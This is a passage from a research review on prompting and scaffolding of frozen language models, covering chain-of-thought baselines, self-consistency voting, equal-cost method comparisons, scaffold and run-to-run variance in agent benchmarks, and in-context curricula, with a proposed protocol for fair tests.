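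Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude and says that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* leaves more room for step-by-step guidance. It suggests starting with general instructions and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt fails.

The companies agree less about examples. In its guide for o-series models, OpenAI suggests trying without examples first and warns that examples can give poor results if they don't closely match the instructions. Anthropic and Google recommend examples even for models that reason. Anthropic describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says that worked examples shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its reasoning. Both positions are compatible with Pushkin and colleagues' findings. Examples pull a model towards a particular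 style and format, which is useful when the user wants them but distracting when the user only wants the right answer.

All three companies also recommend asking a model to check its work, although the need for this varies even within one family of models. Anthropic reports that asking a model to verify its answer against stated criteria reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. But it advises removing this request for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work well, because the request adds tokens and delay.

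These guides give little or no data to support their advice. The companies can test their own models far more widely than outsiders can, but unless they publish the results, nobody else can tell whether a hand-written plan lowers a model's score by half a point or by ten points.

### Which guidance keeps its value

Splitting a task into separate model calls is also somewhat less necessary than it used to be. According to Anthropic, current Claude models handle most multi-step reasoning internally and can delegate parts of a task to other agents without being told to. A fixed chain of calls is still useful when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce a particular order.

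Anthropic says the most common chain verifies and refines an answer. The model writes a draft in the first call, reviews it against criteria in the second, and revises it in the third. Because the calls are separate, the developer can record the draft, run tests on it or route it differently depending on the review. The chain helps most when the review adds new information, such as the result of running the code, which can reveal an error that even long reasoning missed. OpenAI likewise advises giving GPT-5.5 tools for checking its output, such as unit tests for a program or a rendered image of a web page.

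Scaffolds can still produce large gains for strong models. Voting on each move greatly improved o4-mini's results on the checkers puzzle, and the recursive scaffold did the same for GPT-5.2 on long problems, especially with hints about how to split them. These scaffolds added something that a single answer lacked: repeated attempts at each step, a way to run code, or a person's knowledge of how to divide the problem. In contrast, splitting factual questions into separate calls gave GPT-5.1 no new facts and mostly lowered its accuracy.

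Models that reason by default therefore now gain little from being asked to think step by step, or from examples meant only to make them show their working. They probably also gain little from detailed plans for ordinary problems, though the evidence for this is mostly the developers' own claims. Guidance still helps when it provides information about the task, an external check, or a structure for work that is too long or error-prone for one answer.

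Instructions to split a task helped Qwen3-8B with tool use, where it seldom split tasks unprompted, but they became partly unnecessary once Xu and colleagues had trained the model on the results. A prompt that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful for its successor. For moving to GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works, then adjusting it against representative examples instead of carrying over every old instruction.

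## Why are the gains from guidance hard to measure?

OpenAI advises adjusting a prompt against representative examples, but this is useful only if testing on those examples can show whether the prompt helped. Such a test is fairly simple for a training curriculum. Researchers train copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of weight updates, changing only the order of the problems, and then test every copy on the same unseen problems. Mordig and colleagues did this and found that random and easy-to-hard training gave nearly equal scores, so they could conclude that order had made little difference.

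Tests of guidance at inference usually lack some of the controls needed to isolate its effect. A training curriculum can be compared with random order, but a frozen model has no equally natural baseline, because it always needs some prompt and may reason step by step whatever the prompt asks. Guided models also tend to write more text, which can raise accuracy by itself. The guidance may contain hints or feedback that the unguided model never gets. And a designer who revises a prompt after seeing its score on the test questions is no longer testing it on unseen questions.

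### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Researchers usually measure the gain from a chain of thought as the model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it answers directly. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from also writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition, so the difference may not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

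To measure the effect, they put every question to each model in three ways:

- For a chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to think step by step before answering.
- For a *requested* direct answer, the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- For a *forced* direct answer, the prompt makes the same request, but the researchers also write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

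The study tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion weights each. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The study ran all three conditions with the same 24 prompt templates, which differed in wording and layout, and averaged the results.

When asked for only the answer, the models often wrote more. On both mathematics sets, 43% of these requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and on GSM8K the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A language model checked a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in about two thirds of the long ones on mathematics and in at most 1% of the short ones. The unrequested reasoning also improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models were right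 only 17.7% of the time when forced to answer directly, and 46.9% of the time when asked to think step by step.

The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the kind of direct answer used for comparison. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, ran with its reasoning mode switched off, yet it still wrote long answers to 79% of MATH-500 questions when direct answers were requested. Asking it for a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The 2.7-point gain is a poor measure of how much written reasoning matters to this model, because the model was mostly reasoning even when asked for a direct answer.

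Which models appear to gain most also depends on which of the two baselines is used. For each pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more from a chain of thought, using first one baseline and then the other. Switching baselines reversed the answer for 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, with the lowest rate on BIG-Bench Hard and the highest on MATH-500. Switching between two prompt templates with the same baseline reversed it for only 4% to 8%.

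Support for the common claim that a chain of thought helps larger models more can depend on how answers are obtained. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight model series when Ariel and colleagues used requested answers but in only four when they used forced ones.

The measured effect of examples changed sign depending on whether answers were requested or forced. Five solved GSM8K questions, shown with answers but no working, lowered the average accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points and raised that of forced answers by 2.9. The models copied the format of the examples, so the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. Much of the apparent harm came from losing reasoning that the models had been doing without being asked. Pushkin and colleagues found small gains from "Let's think step by step" for their two stronger models, but these are also hard to interpret because those models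 were free to reason without the instruction.

### Correcting for the unrequested reasoning

Sometimes a simple correction is enough. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy when forced, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then its requested accuracy is

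R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7. The calculation uses only the lengths of the requested answers, so an evaluator can estimate w without knowing which answers are right.

The table shows how many pairs of models rank in a different order under the two baselines, before and after the correction. For BIG-Bench Hard, it gives results under two scoring methods because many models left out the required answer box.

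| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Pairs reversed | Pairs still reversed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 84 of 406 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer box required | 32% | 68 of 378 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, any readable answer | 32% | 85 of 378 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, any readable answer | 37% | 84 of 406 | 88 |

The correction fails on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers are long names, so a long reply may contain no reasoning, and a chain of thought hardly helped there anyway. The correction works only partly on GSM8K. More than a third of the long answers just restated the question or added other text, so w is higher than the share of answers in which the models reasoned.

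The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for bare answers should measure gains against requested answers, because those are what it would otherwise get. Forced answers come closer to showing what written reasoning adds, but starting a model's reply for it can change its behaviour in other ways. One Qwen model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones, even though it seldom wrote any working when asked for a bare answer.

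Evaluators may have little choice of baseline for the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An evaluator can get a direct answer from such a model only by asking for one or by writing the start of the reply, and the reasoning that training put into the weights becomes part of the baseline.

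### Accuracy from repeated sampling

Guidance usually uses extra tokens. Self-consistency uses them more simply, by having a model answer the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With 40 samples per question, it raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The prompts contained the same eight worked examples in both cases, so the gain came without extra guidance.

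Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If it answers nine times independently, the right answer wins the vote when at least five of the nine are right. The probability of that is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. The sum is about 0.73. Voting has added 13 points without telling the model anything about the problem. A guided method that also makes nine calls and reaches 70% would look ten points better than a single answer, but it would have used its calls less well than a plain vote.

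Voting reinforces the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote among nine answers lowers its accuracy to 27%. Gains on a whole benchmark are therefore smaller than the example suggests. If the model's success rate is 80% on half the questions and 40% on the other half, a single answer is still right 60% of the time, but a vote among nine is right only about 62% of the time, because the losses on the hard half nearly cancel the gains on the easy half. These figures assume that the right answer needs a majority. When the wrong answers are scattered, it can win with well under half the votes.

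Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for essays because two good ones are unlikely to match word for word.

### Comparisons at equal cost

*Reasoning in Token Economies* by Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) was an early systematic comparison of reasoning methods using similar amounts of computation. Most of its experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 questions from each of five datasets and at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The methods included plan-and-solve prompting, least-to-most prompting, multi-agent debate and Reflexion. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model receive one another's answers and revise their own. In Reflexion, a model evaluates its own answer and, if it finds a fault, analyzes the mistake and tries again.

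Self-consistency usually matched or beat all of these methods when given a comparable budget. On HotpotQA, plan-and-solve did better when combined with voting. The clearest exception was tree of thoughts on the game of 24. With GPT-4, tree of thoughts stayed well ahead of repeated sampling, which soon stopped improving with more samples. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tree of thoughts fell well behind.

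The difference seems to depend on how well a model can judge partial or finished work. When Wang, Jain and colleagues replaced GPT-4's ratings of game positions with random ones, the search's success rate dropped steeply. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when the model was told whether its answer was right, but not when GPT-4 had to judge for itself. GPT-4 accepted 99% of the correct GSM8K answers it checked, but also 84% of the wrong ones. Debate had another weakness, which was that the copies' answers grew more alike with each round, so later rounds added little useful information to a vote.

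Those models are from 2023, and the comparison used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no error margins, so it can't settle differences of a few points. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with a stricter design, testing seven methods on three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For every question, Mirzaei sampled 16 chains of thought and drew random subsets from them to estimate the accuracy of self-consistency at any budget up to 16 samples. Mirzaei then compared each method with self-consistency at the same number of generated tokens, including those in criticisms and discarded drafts.

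The table gives the results for the 3-billion-weight model on MATH-500.

| Method | Tokens per question | Correct (%) | Self-consistency at the same cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 550 | 61.3 | 55.7 |
| Plan-and-solve | 588 | 60.7 | 55.8 |
| Reflexion | 2,592 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Self-Refine (three rounds of criticism and rewriting) | 2,705 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| Reflexion, made to retry three times | 3,289 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
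| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 4,391 | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| Debate (three copies, two rounds) | 4,814 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Debate shows why the choice of comparison matters. It scored 2.7 points above a single chain of thought, which a paper could present as a gain from debating, but 2.4 points below self-consistency at the same cost. (Both gaps are small enough to be chance.)

The first two rows have a different explanation. One chain of thought and plan-and-solve always took the model's most likely next word, while self-consistency chose words with some randomness. A single random sample happened to do worse on these questions. Plan-and-solve did no better than one chain of thought under the same setting.

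In 36 comparisons with self-consistency, no method was reliably better. The method was reliably worse in ten comparisons, and the other 26 showed no clear difference. These counts correct for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. Under a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons at once, the method was reliably worse in two.

All ten losses came from methods in which the model assesses or rewrites its own work. Best of eight, in which the model picks one of its eight answers, gives the clearest evidence because the same answers can be put to a vote instead. For the 3-billion-weight model on MATH-500, voting got 69.3% right and the model's own choice got 52.0%. For the 7-billion-weight model, the gap shrank to one or two points and could be due to chance, but Self-Refine and the forced version of Reflexion still lost 3.6 to 10.1 points.

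By logging how often Reflexion's retry step ran, Mirzaei also found that the smallest model never retried. It judged its first answer correct on every question, so its "Reflexion" run was just a single chain of thought. The final scores alone would not have shown this.

The study provides less evidence about guidance in general than its title might suggest. Plan-and-solve is the only one of the seven methods that mainly directs how a model approaches a problem, and Mirzaei tested it only on the two smaller models. The experiment did not include least-to-most prompting or a curriculum. With 150 questions, it can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Mirzaei ran each method that involves randomness only once. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to voting, and none of the models has more than 7 billion weights.

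Guidance can still be worth the extra compute. Repeated sampling can't help much when nearly every attempt fails, as in the game of 24. Splitting a problem into steps can also make voting more effective, since voting on each step solved a million-move puzzle that voting on whole solutions could not have solved. But a comparison with a single chain of thought can't establish such an advantage, because the methods must be compared at equal compute.

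### Wording, answer formats and luck

Even when methods use the same amount of compute, a result may depend on one sentence of the prompt. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the request for a bare answer. They compared how much pairs of models gained on GSM8K over a baseline without guidance. When the baseline was the models' answers to this request, switching versions reversed which model gained more in 13% of pairs. When the models were forced to give a bare answer, this happened in only 1% of pairs. If the request didn't mention working, every answer on GSM8K was long. If it told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Ariel and colleagues also list 25 published claims about which models benefit from a prompting method, and most of these rest on a single prompt, or a single set of examples, for each method.

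A grader that accepts only one answer format can make better formatting look like better reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, placing five examples before the requested answers seemed to raise accuracy by 21.7 points. When the grader also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain was 1.4 points. The examples had mainly taught the models to use the answer box, raising its use from 56% to 99% of the time. That is useful if another program has to read the answers.

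Luck matters most for agents, whose work on one task can run to hundreds of steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, and ran each configuration ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness. Runs on the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

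If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A new scaffold with no effect would then appear at least two points better about one time in six. More runs reduce this risk, but detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. On 500 tasks, 36 runs require 18,000 attempts. Few studies of guidance use nearly this many runs, and EvoCurr, with one success in five runs, is an extreme case.

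The same randomness can make a scaffold's guidance look more effective than it is. In one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. A scaffold that could detect a correct repair and retried up to five times until it got one would therefore gain more than 18 points without guiding the model.

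### Credit shared between model and scaffold

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and researchers disagree about how much the scaffold contributes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", collects some of the largest gaps between one model's scores in different scaffolds. On one public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

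Other comparisons found much smaller effects on accuracy but large effects on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, most of them within the margin of error. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Yet one model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

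These results need not conflict. A general-purpose scaffold may lack tools that a software task needs, while scaffolds built for programming offer much the same abilities. How much the scaffold seems to matter therefore depends on which ones a researcher compares. Similarly, the choice of model accounts for a low share of the variation in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* because the three models are all strong and have similar success rates.

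*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a ranking can be trusted beyond the conditions of the test. A score of 0 means the ranking is all noise, and 1 means it would hold up under new conditions. Across 22 benchmarks, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models regardless of scaffold scored 0.15 to 0.84.

Adding more tasks does little to fix this. Let V be the variance in scores that comes from the models themselves, and let U be the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. With s scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

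V / (V + U/s).

If U equals V, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.83 with five. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues examined, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. They advise evaluators to find out what limits the reliability of the claim they want to make and spend their budget on that.

If a scaffold helps one model, part of the gain may come from a good match between the two. Testing that pair on thousands of tasks will measure its gain precisely, but gives little evidence of how much the scaffold would help another model.

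### Results that expire with the model

Gains from guidance measured on one model may shrink on the next, which usually arrives soon. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects SWE-bench scores for several scaffolds with two generations of Claude. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, so the choice of scaffold seemed to be worth up to 20 points. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Keeping one scaffold and replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 24.2 points, which is more than the spread between scaffolds for the older model.

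The comparison is rough because the newer scores cover fewer scaffolds and mix two models, and because scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. Still, a developer who spent months on the best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have lost most of that advantage. Newer Claude models have since replaced all the models compared here.

Training curricula also become outdated, but their results remain in the trained weights, whereas a gain from guidance lasts only while someone runs the same model with the same guidance. Published tests also lag well behind the models people use. Mirzaei's study appeared in July 2026 but used small open models from 2024 because they are cheap to run thousands of times. Researchers seldom have the budget to test guidance carefully on a new model, so they either use an older one or test less thoroughly.

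### Scoring improvement round by round

Most benchmarks record only a system's final answer, so they don't show whether guidance improved the answer along the way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *EvoCodeBench* to track this improvement. It contains 3,822 programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against hidden tests. Their experiments used five programming languages and 100 recent problems, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

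The benchmark compares two agents that use the same frozen model. One submits a single program, while the other can revise its program up to three times. Before each revision, the second agent receives its previous program and the website's verdict, including any error message or the details of a failed test. The benchmark records the verdict, running time and memory use after each round, and compares accepted programs with human submissions.

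The table shows how many of the 100 problems each agent solved with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model.

| Language | One submission | Up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79 | 87 |
| C++ | 84 | 99 |
| Java | 84 | 98 |
| Go | 82 | 95 |
| Kotlin | 75 | 95 |

The gains are large, and some of their causes are visible. For example, nine of the first Go programs and eight of the first Kotlin programs would not compile, but all of the revised ones did. Error messages give a model outside information about exactly what to fix, which self-criticism lacks.

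However, the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed, because the revising agent gets up to four submissions and the other agent gets one. A fairer comparison would let the other agent write up to four fresh programs, stopping when the website accepted one. If each attempt had a 79% chance of success on every Python problem, that agent would solve 99.8% of them. The true figure would be lower because some problems are harder and the agent would fail them all four times, but it could easily match the revising agent's 87%.

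The feedback used to revise a program comes from the same hidden tests that determine its score. When a program gives a wrong answer, the revision prompt includes the input it failed on and the expected output. LeetCode users can get these details too, so the setting is realistic for that website, but a programmer writing new software has no online judge to provide them.

The published curves also don't show whether the agents' answers improve from round to round. Zhang and colleagues plot running totals as the agents work through the 100 problems, so a rising curve mostly reflects the number of problems attempted. Since the benchmark stores every round, they could plot the share solved after each revision against the tokens used, next to a curve for fresh attempts. That would show when a fresh attempt becomes a better use of tokens than another revision.

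### A protocol for a fair test

No single study discussed here applies every control, but each control is feasible, and most are cheap. Mirzaei ran the entire equal-cost comparison on one machine without a graphics processor. A fair test of guidance would go roughly as follows:

1. Fix everything except the guidance, including the model version, its effort setting, its tools and the grader. Accept correct answers in any readable format, and report format errors separately.
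2. Write and adjust the prompts on one set of questions, then measure the gain on another.
3. Give the unguided model the same information. If the guidance contains hints, examples or test results, put them in the comparison prompt as well.
4. Word the direct prompt as users would, and report how many of the direct answers contained reasoning. Add forced answers if the model allows them.
5. Plot the accuracy of repeated sampling against total tokens, and compare the guided method with that curve at the same cost. If the guided method can check its answers against tests, let the fresh attempts use those tests too.
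6. To test a sequence of tasks, run the same tasks in random order as well, skipping any that aren't yet possible. This is the closest match to the control in a training experiment.
7. Try several wordings, and choose the number of questions and runs according to the smallest gain that would matter. With 150 questions, Mirzaei's typical margin of error was about five points either way, and reducing it to two would take about 1,000 questions.
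8. Log what the guidance did on each problem, such as how often the model split it, retried or changed its answer.
9. Repeat the test with several models, and with several scaffolds if the claim is about more than one system. Keep a small version to rerun whenever the model changes.

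## Is guidance at inference less studied than training curricula?

Cheng and colleagues claimed a gap in the amount of research, but whether that gap exists depends on the kind of guidance. Researchers have studied prompting and decomposition heavily. They have done much less work on ordering examples by difficulty, or on choosing a frozen model's next task from its earlier results. Weak controls are not a sign of neglect, because a subject can have hundreds of studies but few well-controlled ones.

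### Counting by kind of guidance

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) searched three databases for papers on prompting, using 44 keywords, and kept 1,565 of the 4,247 records it found as relevant. From these it lists 58 text-based techniques. Nine of these techniques split a problem into parts, including least-to-most prompting, plan-and-solve and tree of thoughts. The true number of papers was probably higher, because the language model that did much of the sorting found only 75% of the relevant papers in a test against human labels. The report's last revision was in February 2025, so it also misses nearly two years of work.

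The count doesn't show whether guidance at inference is less studied than training curricula, because Schulhoff and colleagues excluded papers that focus on training. But it is strong evidence that many people have studied how to guide a frozen model.

Decomposition has its own survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers only methods that leave the main model's weights unchanged. It sorts them by who splits the problem (a person, the model or both) and by whether the parts run in sequence, in parallel or as a tree. The methods extend to questions about images and video and to systems that look up documents.

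Example order gets far less attention. Schulhoff and colleagues treat it as one of six design decisions for a few-shot prompt, but none of the few-shot techniques they describe arranges examples from easy to hard. The closest, complexity-based prompting, chooses examples by difficulty and prefers hard ones. Dong and colleagues list 12 representative methods for preparing examples. Six choose the examples, four generate or reformat them, and two order them. Of those two, only ICCL, by Liu and colleagues, goes from easy to hard. At least six studies, by Liu, Luo, Vu, Ma, Lee, Chung and their respective colleagues, are relevant to in-context curricula.

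Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, attribute the imbalance to a common assumption that the choice of examples affects accuracy far more than their order. In their tests on open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and on GPT-5, however, reordering one set of examples changed scores about as much as swapping in an entirely different set. They chose good orders by their scores on separate development questions, so the result is a reason to study order but doesn't show that easy-to-hard is better than any other order.

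The best available count of work on adaptive task sequencing is the citation list in *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026). It includes ten works in which a system generates practice tasks to train a model's weights, and three in which it generates them to build a memory that a model can use without training. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes self-generated practice as mainly a training signal. For example, *GRADUS* (2026) generates increasingly demanding tasks to train a model with 30 billion weights. The model's score on a customer-service benchmark rose from 59% to 89%.

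### What authors say about their own areas

Citation lists do not include all the research in an area, and Edy, Choi and their colleagues had reason to present their approach as unusual. Reviewers expect something new, so papers usually open by explaining what earlier work has missed. Authors can also make almost any area look neglected by defining it narrowly enough.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues wrote that "there has been little exploration of curricula within in-context learning". This is fair, as the literature is small, but their reference list omits ICCL, from 2024, and the work of Luo, Vu and Ma on difficulty in prompts.

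Researchers also describe training curricula as understudied. Mordig and colleagues call the effect of curricula on compositional reasoning "largely underexplored", though they also say that developers commonly use curricula both during and after pretraining. Parashar, Chen and their colleagues had compared curricula with random order on graded puzzles the year before. Mordig and colleagues were pointing to a narrower gap, the lack of a systematic test of the kind they then ran. If such statements were good evidence, they would show that both training and in-context curricula are neglected.

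Even within one paper, the size of a research gap can depend on how it is defined. Edy and colleagues name Voyager, SkillWeaver and Preping in their review of related work as earlier systems that generate tasks to build a memory. But when they choose methods to compare with their own, they call Preping the only one they know of that builds memory from self-generated tasks.

### Similar work under other names

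A search for "curriculum" would miss much of the relevant research, because its authors describe it as work on self-evolving agents, agent memory or prompt optimisation. *EvoDS* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) trains the weights of its own agent, but cites many studies that improve an agent's prompts, memories, tools or skills without training its weights. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys skill libraries built around frozen agents and credits Voyager with pioneering them. Prompt optimisation has a survey too, *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*.

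*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a system's prompts by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. It runs the system on a small random batch of tasks, then gives a language model the transcripts, scores and any error messages and asks it to rewrite one prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next candidate to revise from those that score best on at least one validation problem, so a prompt that is mediocre on average can still be chosen if it solves something the others don't. Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts.

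In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps a playbook of short notes. After attempting a task, the model turns what it learned into new notes, which a program adds without rewriting the rest. In an earlier method that rewrote all the notes, the model at one step condensed 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. The playbook improved on strong earlier methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

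Like adaptive task sequencing, both systems attempt tasks, score the attempts and store the lessons, but neither chooses tasks by difficulty. GEPA draws its batches at random, and when Zhang and colleagues tested learning during use, they gave every method the tasks in the same shuffled order.

Preping and Daedalus do choose the tasks. Both generate practice tasks before an agent meets any real ones. Preping steers towards tools the agent has seldom used and away from impossible requests, whereas Daedalus adjusts difficulty as follows:

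1. One model explores the environment and proposes a task.
2. A second model, the solver, attempts it, and a third judges the result.
3. After each failure, another model writes or revises a piece of advice, and the solver tries again with the advice in its prompt.
4. If the solver succeeds three times in a row after at least one failure, the system keeps the advice.
5. If the solver never fails, the first model makes the task harder. If it fails eight times, the first model makes the task easier.

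The stored advice raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44.3% to 60.2% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Adjusting the difficulty may have contributed little. When Edy and colleagues ran steps 2 to 4 on the benchmark's own training tasks, without changing their difficulty, the success rate was 60.8%. But those tasks probably resemble the test tasks more closely, which may have made up for the lack of adjustment, so the comparison doesn't show how much adjusting the difficulty contributed.

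| System | What it stores | How it gets its tasks | Does difficulty follow results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | Random batches | No |
| Agentic Context Engineering | Short notes | Shuffled order | No |
| Preping | Short notes | Generates them for variety and feasibility | No |
| Voyager | Programs | Generates them from possessions and past results | Partly |
| EvoCurr | Strategies and scripts | Generates them on the way to a fixed target | Yes |
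| Daedalus | Advice | Generates them, then revises them | Yes |

Adaptive guidance is widely studied if the term covers any method that uses experience to improve a frozen model's prompts or memory. There are few examples of methods that use the model's results to set the difficulty of its next task, and none of the three in the table isolates the effect of difficulty.

### Why some parts have so few studies

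The evidence for the possible reasons for this shortage is indirect, because researchers seldom say in their papers why they chose one subject over another. A good explanation must also account for why researchers have studied decomposition heavily, even though it requires extra model calls, leaves the weights unchanged and can lose its value once models learn to split problems unprompted. There is good evidence that this loss of value occurs, but the idea that it discourages research is only conjecture.

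Some guidance leaves something lasting to publish or reuse. An easier problem written for one hard problem has little further use, but stored text can work in other models. Edy and colleagues generated advice with models from three families and tested it on one model from each. The advice helped in all six cross-family pairings, and GPT-5.4-mini gained about as much from Qwen's advice (16.8 points) as from advice generated with its own family (15.9). However, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that performance drops when stored text passes from a strong model to a weak one, though less with its own method than with earlier ones. Training can waste experience too. According to *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (2026), systems that invent their own practice tasks usually discard the solutions after using them to update the weights.

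Recurring cost is a drawback of methods that work on one problem at a time, but practising in advance largely avoids it. Edy and colleagues spent about $110 generating their AppWorld advice. Running the 168 test tasks cost $3.20 with or without the advice. Choi and colleagues found that using a finished set of notes on AppWorld cost about a third as much as updating notes during use.

A better explanation for the shortage of adaptive sequencing is that it needs an automatic score and adjustable difficulty, while ordinary decomposition needs neither. Edy and colleagues note that most environments lack curated tasks and a checker, so they used a language model as the judge. On one of their three benchmarks, about one in seven attempts that the judge passed had failed. Requiring three successes in a row gives limited protection against luck. If a solver passed a task half the time whatever advice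 it received, the loop would still accept the advice about 53% of the time, because the solver can fail up to seven times before it succeeds three times in a row.

But GRPO also needs scores, so the need for scores alone can't explain why researchers have worked more on training. It may be easier to collect training problems with known answers than to score answers to a user's new problem, but this is also conjecture.

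*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two technical obstacles to finding a good order for examples. First, most search methods rate each candidate order by the model's predictions over a fixed set of labels, which open-ended answers don't have. Second, the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of examples. One benchmark includes tasks with 31 examples, which have about 8 × 10³³ possible orders. These obstacles help explain why few researchers search for the best order in reasoning tasks, but not the lack of work on easy-to-hard order, because sorting by difficulty takes only one score per example.

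Sparse theory is a weak explanation, because developers adopted training curricula without a settled theory of when they help.

Ordering examples by difficulty may also often gain little, as Vu and colleagues found, and researchers may drop such projects or not publish them. There is no direct evidence for this either. If it is true, there are few papers partly because the effect is small, and the published gains probably overstate it.
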